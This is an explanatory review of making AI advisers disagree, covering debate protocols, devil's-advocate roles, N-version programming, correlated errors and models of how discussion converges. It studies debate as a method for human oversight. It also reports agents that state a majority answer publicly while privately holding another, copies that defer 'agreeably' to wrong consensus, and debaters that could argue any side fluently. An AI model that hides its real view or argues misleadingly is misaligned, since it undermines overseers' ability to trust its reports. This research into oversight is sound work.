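# Assigned dissent among AI advisers: debate, opposing roles and shared errors

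## Why an overseer might make AI advisers disagree

An AI adviser is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) whose answer or argument a person consults before making a decision. People who oversee important decisions increasingly use AI advisers, and when an adviser overlooks something, the person can overlook it too. One proposed remedy is assigned dissent, in which someone instructs or trains AI advisers to disagree, regardless of how each would answer if simply asked the question. Human groups have long appointed devil's advocates to argue against the favoured option. Researchers proposed a version for AI systems in 2018 and have tried several with language models since 2023.

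Suppose an official has to approve or reject a safety report on a chemical store. The report's case for safety depends on two cooling pumps. If one fails, the other is meant to keep the tanks cold. But a wiring diagram in the appendix shows that both pumps draw power from the same circuit, so one blown fuse would stop both. The official asks an AI adviser whether the report is sound. The adviser lists the two pumps as a strength and recommends approval.

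She could seek a second opinion by putting the same question to three copies of the same model. If the first copy missed the circuit by chance, another may catch it. If the model habitually misses this kind of flaw, all three will probably recommend approval, and she will feel more confident without having learned anything new.

The overseer could tell one copy of the AI to object to the report, but that copy will object whether or not the report is flawed. It may trace the wiring and find the fault, or it may complain about the evacuation signs, and she has to work out which complaint matters.

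An overseer could also consult models from three different companies, which would give her vendor diversity. The companies trained their models separately, so one may catch what her first adviser missed. But the models may still have shared errors, meaning they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. She would also have two more suppliers to deal with.

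### How copies of one model come to differ

A trained language model has a fixed set of numerical weights, and a company can run any number of copies from the same weights. An agent is one running copy with its own prompt, the text it receives before it produces anything. Whoever set up the service writes the system prompt, the part of that text that comes before the user's question and usually contains any assigned role. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends setting a role in the system prompt to focus the model's "behavior and tone", and gives the example of a single sentence that makes it a coding assistant specialising in Python. Such a sentence can change what an agent concentrates on and how it writes, but it adds nothing to what the model learned in training.

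Two agents with identical prompts can still answer differently because of sampling. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unlikely pick early on can change the rest of the reply, including the verdict. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

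Even then, commercial services can give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0; if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order of the sums, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token the model picks.

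Sampling a model several times reveals its uncertainty much better than its consistent errors. If a model recommends approving the official's report in 70 percent of runs, three copies will all recommend approval about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and she will usually see some disagreement. If it recommends approval in 98 percent of runs, all three will do so 94 percent of the time. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that copies tended to give different answers where the underlying model was uncertain. When the model is consistently wrong, the official needs some other source of disagreement.

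### Four ways to arrange the advisers

The evidence concerns four arrangements. In the simplest, multi-agent discussion, no agent is assigned a side. Agents answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. Papers usually call this multi-agent debate. In Du and colleagues' protocol, each agent first answers alone. The software then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds and gave every copy the same prompt, so the copies differed only through random sampling.

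In one example, two AI agents were asked for the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answered 225 and the second 595. After reading each other's working, the first changed its answer to 560 and the second kept its own. After another exchange, both gave the correct answer, 595.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure into symbols. For a question x, agent i draws a first answer y_i(0). In round t it reads R_i(t), the answers that it and the agents it can observe gave in the round before, and produces

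y_i(t) = D(x, R_i(t)),

where D stands for one round of discussion. After T rounds a voting rule picks the most common final answer. Set T to zero and the agents never exchange anything; what remains is a plain majority vote, which makes it the natural yardstick for judging whether the talking helped.

Du and colleagues reported that their groups sometimes settled with full confidence on a wrong answer. They described the agents as rather "agreeable", perhaps because models are trained to follow instructions and please users. When they worded the prompt so that agents held on to their own solutions, the discussions lasted longer. In side experiments they also gave the copies different personas and paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard, so this research has included both of the official's remedies from the start.

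In fixed-side debate, two agents each receive an answer to defend, neither may switch, and a judge decides between them. The format descends from a zero-sum game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In that game, both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the more true and useful information.

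"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports beforehand. She only has to assess the last point in dispute, and if both agents argue as well as possible, that point stands in for all the arguments they left out. The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can do only a limited (polynomial) amount of computation, and who checks a single proposed answer, can settle problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. The same judge watching two perfect debaters can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. With human judges and real systems,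 the method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper calls an empirical matter.

The agents in that proposal chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Irving and colleagues fixed the sides only in a small test, in which one program argued for the true label of a handwritten digit and another for a false one. Later experimenters made fixed sides standard. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters nearly identical prompts, each with a different answer to defend. The debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, they wrote their arguments at the same time, using no more than 150 words each.

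Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, went further. They forbade their debaters to concede and required each one to keep to a general view of the topic, even where it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Under these rules, a debater may have to argue against its sincere view, meaning the answer it gives when nobody has assigned it a side. If both debaters are copies of one model, at least one will usually be arguing against that answer.

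A devil's advocate inside a panel attacks whatever answer the panel favours and has none of its own to defend. An early example of a similar role appears in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), where an affirmative agent speaks first, a negative agent is told to disagree with it, and a third agent acts as judge and can end the exchange after any round. By contrast, the advocate in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of panels that propose diagnoses from a clinical note, is told to challenge every diagnosis but to vote for removing one only if it has a specific counterargument grounded in the note, and otherwise to vote for keeping it.

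This difference would matter to the official because the fact that an advocate objected is itself evidence of a problem with the report only if the advocate was free to hold back. An advocate that had to object would do so whether the report was good or bad, so she could go only by the content of the objection.

In a panel of personas, a prompt gives each agent a character, a profession or a style of reasoning. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used such a panel to grade the quality of written answers. All agents used the same model and the same prompt template, in which only the role description differed. They spoke in turn or simultaneously and were not asked to reach a consensus. The system then took a majority vote or averaged their scores.

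These arrangements can also be combined. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a single Microsoft-built system that plays five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, and others choose tests, watch costs and check for consistency, while "Dr. Challenger" looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the panel correctly diagnosed 79.9 percent of a set of hard published cases at an estimated $2,397 per case, compared with 78.6 percent at $7,850 for o3 alone. These figures don't show how much Dr. Challenger contributed, because the five roles were tested together.

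*Minority Sentinel* (2026) gives its agents different personas and uses a different vendor's model for each. An OpenAI model plays a rigorous auditor, a Google model a balanced analyst and an Anthropic model an intuitive challenger. The auditor's prompt tells it to keep its answer unless it finds a real error in its own reasoning, while the challenger's prompt describes it as sometimes swayed by confident-sounding arguments. So a persona can set how easily an agent gives way as well as how it thinks. Because the personas and vendors vary together, if this panel did well, one could not tell which was responsible.

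Most of these roles come from prompts, but training can produce them too. Irving and colleagues intended their debate game as a training method in which agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) applies that method to language models. Khan and colleagues strengthened a debater's arguments without changing its weights, by generating up to sixteen versions of an argument and having another model pick the most persuasive. An office that rents its adviser can always prompt it to take a role, but would need the model's weights or the vendor's help to train it as a debater.

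The protocols from 2018 and 2023 used models far weaker than any the official would consult in 2026, and their designs remain more relevant than their scores.

### Why one vendor is attractive

Assigned dissent is easy to arrange. The official's office already has a contract for one model, and it can create a second role by writing a paragraph of text. To run their debates, Du and colleagues only had to send text and receive text, which any customer can do.

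Security may matter more than convenience. A safety report on a chemical store describes how to make the store fail, and each additional vendor is another organisation that receives it, whose staff, storage and subcontractors someone must review. Vendors also withdraw models and change their terms, so a procedure that needs three vendors stops when any one of them drops out. A company that builds AI systems and wants advice about its own would have to get the second opinion from a competitor, and few companies will want to send a competitor their internal safety files. Using copies of one model avoids these problems and probably saves money, though the saving depends on what the alternative models cost.

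Telling one copy of a model to object may not expose an error that all the copies share. In N-version programming, engineers pay separate teams to write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes, but copies of one model are not separate in that sense. Whether the assigned role helps depends largely on why the adviser missed the circuit. If the model can read wiring diagrams but did not check this one, an instruction to look for common causes of failure may be enough. If it cannot read them, no role will help, and the copy told to object will object to something other than the circuit.

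### Three questions to keep apart

Whether assigned dissent works depends on three questions, each of which needs its own measurement. To find out whether an assigned role changes which errors a model makes, a researcher can compare the mistakes of differently instructed copies before any exchange. Comparing answers before and after discussion shows whether the differences survive once the agents read one another's answers. Whether the person receiving the advice decides better can only be measured by observing people decide with and without the extra advice.

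Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. If the copy assigned to object finds the shared circuit, the role has changed the errors. But when that copy discusses the report with two copies that recommend approval, it may give way. The official then receives wrong unanimity, in which every agent ends on the same incorrect answer.

Ordering an adviser never to concede would prevent that, but it would guarantee only that some disagreement lasts. The adviser could object to the evacuation signs for ten rounds without anyone addressing the fuse that the pumps share.

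Even if the right objection reaches her intact, she may discount it because she knows the copy had to object. She may also decline to approve a report with nothing wrong in it because the objection to it is fluent.

Assigning opposite sides can also improve the overseer's decision when the models make the same errors. Two copies of a model that would both recommend approval if asked plainly can still argue opposite sides. The copy arguing for rejection has to cite something, which may prompt her to open the appendix and look at the wiring herself.

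Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate between copies of one model can help people judge a claim, but that some assigned differences among AI judges fade when they deliberate. In the first case, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic was correct. People chose the right statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent after it. The AI judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to hold opposite starting beliefs. When three of them deliberated without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answers 25.1 percent of the time and those in the majority 8.2 percent. The people were online participants who each judged a single debate and had no report to sign, and an official who must answer for her decision may read the same arguments quite differently.

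## How much a second opinion is worth when errors are shared

Engineers built second opinions into aircraft and railway software long before anyone consulted a language model. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer gives each version the same input, and the system acts on the majority output. Two versions that disagree can't form a majority, but their disagreement still gives a warning. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed.

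The argument for paying for two versions depends on the assumption that they fail independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data, checks fifteen mostly geometrical conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of another version that they had good reason to trust.

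Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases with two or more failures. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above that, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

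Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of the two. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed each involved programs from both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teacher.

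Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one problem, and that their result did not mean N-version programming was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

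Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined different coding tools, models and programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

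Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by removing mistakes that only one program made. It didn't remove the mistakes that programs shared. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of cases in which at least two of the programs in each language failed together.

### Why separate advisers fail together

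Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if nobody copied anybody. Their model starts from a quantity θ(x), the chance that a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. For an AI adviser, x is a question and θ(x) is the chance that one sampled reply gets it wrong. Two copies reply separately, so both get question x wrong with probability θ(x)². Over all the questions they will face, the chance that both fail is

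E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average over questions and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from question to question. The first term, E[θ]², is what someone who assumed independence would calculate. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least that high, and it is equal only if every question is equally hard. If the official learns that one copy got a question wrong, she has also learned that the question is probably a hard one, so she should expect the second copy to struggle with it too.

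This model arguably fits copies of a language model better than it fits human teams, because the software draws each reply separately from the same distribution. At a temperature of zero, θ(x) is close to 0 or 1 for each question, so the second copy repeats nearly all of the first copy's errors.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. If adviser A fails on question x with probability θ_A(x) and adviser B with probability θ_B(x), the chance that both fail is

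E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to find the same questions hard, and negative if A tends to do well where B does badly. Managers try to reduce it through forced diversity, requiring the teams to use different programming languages, tests or other methods. If they could make it negative, the two versions would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

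Suppose each adviser is wrong on 62 percent of the tenth of questions that are hard for it and on 2 percent of the rest, or 8 percent overall. If their errors were independent, two advisers would both be wrong on 0.64 percent of questions (0.08 × 0.08). If the same tenth is hard for both, they are both wrong on 3.88 percent, about six times as many. If different tenths are hard for them, the figure falls to 0.28 percent.

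| Which questions are hard | Both of two advisers wrong | Second wrong, given that the first is | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tenth for every adviser | 3.88% | 48.5% | 6.87% |
| No pattern (independent errors) | 0.64% | 8% | 1.82% |
| A different tenth for each adviser | 0.28% | 3.5% | 0.82% |

Partial overlap gives results in between. If half of A's hard questions are also hard for B, both are wrong on 2.08 percent of questions. The pair does better than it would with independent errors only if fewer than a tenth of A's hard questions are also hard for B, which is less overlap than expected by chance.

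The official benefits from this only if she can settle disagreements better than chance. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and she tosses a coin whenever her two advisers disagree. She will be wrong 8 percent of the time in every row of the table, the same as with one adviser. Advisers who find different questions hard are rarely wrong together, but they disagree more often, and her wrong guesses in those cases cancel the gain. If she can pick the right side in 80 percent of disagreements, her error rate falls to 5.5 percent when the advisers find the same questions hard and to 3.4 percent when they don't.

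### Whether different methods produce different errors

Negative covariance is possible, but it isn't safe to assume. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues, in a later review, describe that experiment as rather contrived. They suggest that negative covariance may be little more than an "interesting mathematical curiosity", and see no way to justify assuming it in a real project.

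Forced diversity can help without going that far. If two methods are equally reliable but their hard questions overlap only partly, one version from each will fail together less often than two from the same method. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two versions from the best method can beat a more varied pair if the other method is unreliable enough. Diversity can even harm a majority vote among three, since the vote fails whenever any two versions fail together.

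The official can treat a role prompt as a change of method if it leaves the verdict open. A prompt that helps one copy find the wiring fault may also make it worse at judging the rest of the report, and another prompt may change only the copy's wording. To find out what effect a prompt has had, she has to compare the copies' mistakes.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, made that comparison for programs written by language models. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, varied the programming language and prompting strategy, and calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the gain that would be possible if the programs failed independently. The choice of model mattered much more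 than the prompt. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get diversity from prompts alone, though writing a program is a different task from criticising a safety report.

### The effective number of independent voters

A single number can summarise how much the errors overlap. If n advisers' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the effective number of independent voters is

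n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to a 1965 work by Kish. It follows from how averaging reduces random error. The average of n independent measurements has 1/n of the variance of a single measurement. If the measurements are correlated, their average has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of that variance, the same as the average of n_eff independent measurements. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

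Three voters with uncorrelated errors count as three independent voters. A correlation of 0.1 reduces that to 2.5, 0.25 reduces it to 2, and 0.5 reduces it to 1.5. At a correlation of 1, they count as one. In the worked example, advisers that find the same questions hard have a correlation of 0.44, so three of them are worth about 1.6.

Adding more advisers soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent voters can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.44, even a thousand copies would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent voters. Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth 2.18. Discussion can reduce the number further. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports that three copies of a model were worth barely more than one effective voter after twelve rounds.

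These figures describe how much errors overlap, but they don't predict how well a vote will do. On the hard tenth of questions in the example, each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer. Three copies that share their hard questions reach a wrong majority on 6.87 percent of questions, and five do so on 7.17 percent. With thirteen, the vote is wrong on 8.15 percent, which is worse than asking one copy, and with very many it approaches 10 percent. Yet the formula gives about 2.1 effective voters for thirteen copies, more than it gives for three. Eckhardt and Lee had already proved a general result, that voting does no worse on average than a single version if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail. Without that condition, adding versions can make the system less reliable.

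### What a verdict fixed in advance is worth

All of these calculations assume that each adviser gives the answer it actually reaches. They break down when the official assigns an adviser its verdict. If she tells a second copy to contradict whatever the first one recommends, exactly one of them will be wrong on any yes-or-no question. They never fail together, their errors have a correlation of −1, and the formula for two voters divides by zero. By these measures the second copy is a perfectly complementary adviser, but she could have worked out its verdict herself by reversing the first one.

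Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem explicit. The odds that the report is flawed after she hears an objection are the odds before it multiplied by

P(objection | flawed report) / P(objection | sound report).

Suppose one report in five has a serious flaw, and a sincere adviser objects to 92 percent of flawed reports and 8 percent of sound ones. Its objection is 11.5 times as likely when a report is flawed as when it is sound, so an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 20 percent to 74 percent. An adviser ordered to object does so every time, so its objection leaves the probability at 20 percent. If the official mistakes the assigned objection for a sincere one, she will put the probability at 74 percent when it is still 20 percent.

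So the official can rely only on the reasons and facts that an assigned opponent gives. If the copy points to the wiring diagram, she can check it herself, and a shared circuit is a problem whether or not the copy was told to find one. An objection without a reason would be useful to her only if it came from a sincere adviser.

Someone might reply that the official can learn from how easily the opponent makes its case, even if she can't check every fact. If the copy is told to attack a sound report, it may find only minor faults, such as badly placed evacuation signs, and such a weak attack is a reason to trust the report. Lawyers and teachers who assign sides in practice debates will recognise the idea.

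An assigned opponent's verdict adds no evidence because it is the same in every case, but the strength of its argument can be informative. Suppose that 20 percent of reports are flawed, and that the opponent finds a strong objection to 80 percent of flawed reports and 20 percent of sound ones. A strong objection then multiplies the odds of a flaw by four, which raises the probability from 20 percent to 50 percent. A weak objection divides the odds by four and lowers the probability to about 6 percent.

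The official can use this evidence only if the opponent argues worse when it is wrong and she can tell. A fluent model might write an equally convincing attack on any report. If she rates its objections as strong for 80 percent of flawed reports and 80 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 1 again. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a second debater that can answer back should prevent this.

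Shared errors weaken the evidence too. The official most needs help with flawed reports that the first copy approved, but a second copy is most likely to miss those same flaws. Suppose it finds a strong objection to only 30 percent of these reports, and still finds one to 20 percent of sound reports. A strong objection then multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.5, and a weak one multiplies them by 0.875, which is almost no reassurance. If the model can't read wiring diagrams, its attack on the chemical store will be as weak as its attack on a safe one, and an official who is reassured by that will make the same mistake as her first adviser.

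She could find out how much a weak attack is worth by having the copy attack old reports whose flaws, if any, are already known. These should include some flawed reports that the model approved when she asked it plainly, because an opponent that catches only obvious flaws would be little help with the ones she is likely to miss.

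## Mathematical models of how discussion reaches agreement

The calculations so far treat each adviser's answer as final. In a discussion, agents can revise their answers, so a lone objector can win over the group or give in to it. Mathematical models of this process differ mainly in whether an agent responds to the number of peers behind an answer, the reasons for it, or pressure to fit in.

### Agents that count answers

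Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw an answer. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave that answer.

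Let α be the count for the right answer and A the total of all the counts, so that the agent's belief in the right answer is p = α/A. The agent then sees n answers, including its own last one, and each is right with probability p. On average np of them are right, so its expected new belief is

(α + np) / (A + n) = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Here, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, so on average discussion neither strengthens nor weakens it.

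If the agent with counts of 3 and 2 sees five answers that are each right with probability 0.6, three are right on average, and its expected belief is still (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6. In a particular discussion, though, its belief can rise or fall. There is about an 8 percent chance that all five answers are right, which raises the belief to 0.8, and about the same chance that only one is right, which lowers it to 0.4.

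In this model, voting produces all of the improvement. A single agent is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of five independent agents 68 percent, and a majority of twenty-five 85 percent. Discussion leaves each agent at 60 percent on average and can make the vote slightly less accurate. After one round of discussion, the accuracy of a five-agent vote falls from 68.3 to 66.7 percent, because all five agents have added the same answers to their counts and chance shifts them in the same direction.

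As with the shared hard questions earlier, neither voting nor this kind of discussion helps if the copies usually give the wrong answer.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to match, on average, the beliefs of the agents it can see. Copies with identical prompts that all read one another meet this condition, but copies in a ring, where each reads only its two neighbours, may not. If role prompts give the copies different starting beliefs, individual beliefs can move, but Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale as long as all the agents read one another and have the same total count.

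Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, accuracy stayed at about 80 percent on medical questions but fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic. They describe the lines as "essentially flat", which does not fit the logic result. A flat line is also weak evidence that agents count answers, because agents that weighed every argument would produce one too if their peers talked them out of right answers as often as wrong ones.

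The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the agents' reasons. In the experiments, agents read their peers' full responses, but the equations keep only the final answers. A copy that rejects the report because it traced the wiring to a shared fuse adds one to the count for rejection, and so does a copy that rejects it because of the evacuation signs. Nothing in the update favours the truth, so beliefs do not drift towards it. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which the software kept any right answer an agent gave. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 percent, but the software needed the answer key to identify the right answers.

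Several later papers extend the martingale model. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the martingale as a limiting case. In its tests, Qwen2.5-3B gained little from discussion, as the theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept outperforming a vote. The paper adds a weight for evidence to each answer's count. A right minority then overtakes a wrong majority if its advantage in evidence is larger than its disadvantage in counts and prior belief. If four copies approve the report, one objects and none had a prior leaning, the evidence for the objection must be worth more than three extra copies for the objection to win. The weights only describe what agents do, so they don't explain when a language model will recognise good evidence.

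Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence, which makes belief in the correct answer drift upward if confident agents are more often right. They also prove that starting with more varied answers raises the chance of success without changing how beliefs move afterwards. But the proof assumes that additional distinct answers never reduce that chance, and whether they do is much of what an overseer would want to know. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead adds a term for an agent's private critique of the arguments, which training is meant to align with the truth. Confidence weighting and private critique both break the martingale by adding a signal that favours right answers. Experiments are needed to show whether language models supply such a signal.

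### Copies that repeat a misconception

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, reach a more pessimistic result. In their model an agent reads the question and its peers' messages, infers the idea behind them, and answers from that idea. The weight it gives to an idea θ is

(weight without the other agents) × P(message 1 | θ) × P(message 2 | θ) × …,

with one factor for each message. Repeated messages therefore multiply, where in Choi and colleagues' model they only add.

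In the official's case, one idea might be that the second pump keeps the tanks safe, and another that a single fuse stops both pumps. If an agent considers an approval twice as likely under the first idea as under the second, four approvals multiply the odds in favour of the first by sixteen. The agent treats the approvals as independent evidence, although the same model weights produced all four.

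Estornell and Liu prove that as more identical copies of a model join a debate, the chance that another round will change the group's leading idea approaches zero. Enough similar messages also outweigh both the other messages and the question. They define a misconception as a wrong idea that, to the model, explains more than half of the relevant questions better than the true idea does. The group's expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They doubt that adding different models would help much, because models learn from similar data.

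They tested the effect of repetition by having some of eleven agents give a chosen answer and the rest give a different one, then measuring how often a model that read all eleven answers gave the chosen one. The model did so more often when more agents had given that answer. On three of four benchmarks, discussion also helped less when the agents' first answers were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of text similarity means little.

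These experiments support the claim about repetition better than the claim about misconceptions, because the planted answers came from instructions. The first two theorems also describe groups that grow without limit, while most AI panels have three to ten members. Nobody can observe the ideas in the equations, so Estornell and Liu had to use the similarity of the texts instead.

### Agents that keep disagreement to themselves

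An agent may also know the right answer and not give it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model agents that each have a private answer and a public one, either of which may be right or wrong. Agents see only one another's public answers. Three rates determine what happens:

- The withholding rate, c, is the probability that an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its private answer is different.
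- The internalization rate, a, is the probability that an agent that has withheld its answer then adopts the majority's answer privately as well.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how far open disagreement moves agents towards the truth. It equals ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is the chance that an agent that states its own answer will reconsider when all its peers disagree, and r is the chance that it ends up right if it does. If only a quarter of its peers disagree, the chance of reconsidering is ρ/4.

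The main result concerns a large group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are privately right. Each of those few sees a wrong majority. With probability c it hides its answer, and it is still right in the next round with probability 1 − a. With probability 1 − c it speaks. It then reconsiders because everyone disagrees with it, and it abandons the right answer with probability ρ(1 − r). But its statement also leads other agents to reconsider, and on average brings ρr of them to the right answer. One privately right agent therefore becomes, on average,

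c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r) + ρr) = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

right agents. (The others react one round later, which affects the speed of growth but not whether the minority grows.) The right minority grows if this number is above 1, which happens when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. Rearranging gives the critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a).

If a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the number of right agents is multiplied by 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the minority grows. At a rate of 0.7, the multiplier is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, so the minority shrinks.

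If agents never internalize what they say, c* is 1, and any amount of honesty eventually lets the group recover. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero and the group can't recover even when everyone speaks openly, so an official would gain nothing by ordering her copies to be frank.

The threshold gives the direction of change, but a short discussion may end before that change decides the outcome. For example, a minority whose share grows by 16 percent a round goes from 10 percent of the group to about 16 percent in three rounds and still loses the vote.

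### Testing the withholding model

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-flash. Their main task was a hidden profile, a social psychology puzzle in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know separately. Five copies of a model formed a hiring panel and had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. A shared briefing gave three positive findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each copy also had private findings. Together these favoured the stronger candidate, but at most three copies had enough to get the right answer alone. In each of three rounds, a copy made a public recommendation and could reveal one private finding.

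The researchers obtained a copy's private answer by sending it a separate query with the same information and telling it that nobody on the panel would see the reply. They did not ask for both answers at once because a model that has just given a public answer tends to keep its private answer consistent with it. They do not claim that the private answer is what a model believes.

They also varied the instructions. In one version, the copies were told to answer honestly and that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. In another, they were told to defer to the emerging consensus unless certain it was wrong, and were warned against contradicting the group. A third version added no instructions. Withholding was lowest under the honesty instruction and highest under the cohesion instruction. Across models and instructions, the further withholding was above the critical rate, the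 less discussion improved on the initial vote. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third, MuSiQue, which has free-text answers.

To test whether withholding causes the loss, which a correlation of this kind can't show, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then set the withholding rate themselves for four models. When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer (c = 1), the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When it replaced every public answer with the copy's private one (c = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so there was no hidden disagreement to reveal.

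This result changes what "withholding" means for the newer models. The measure counts every case in which an agent privately disagreed with the majority and then agreed with it in its next public answer, even if its peers had persuaded it. Much of what the model counts as silence may therefore be a change of mind.

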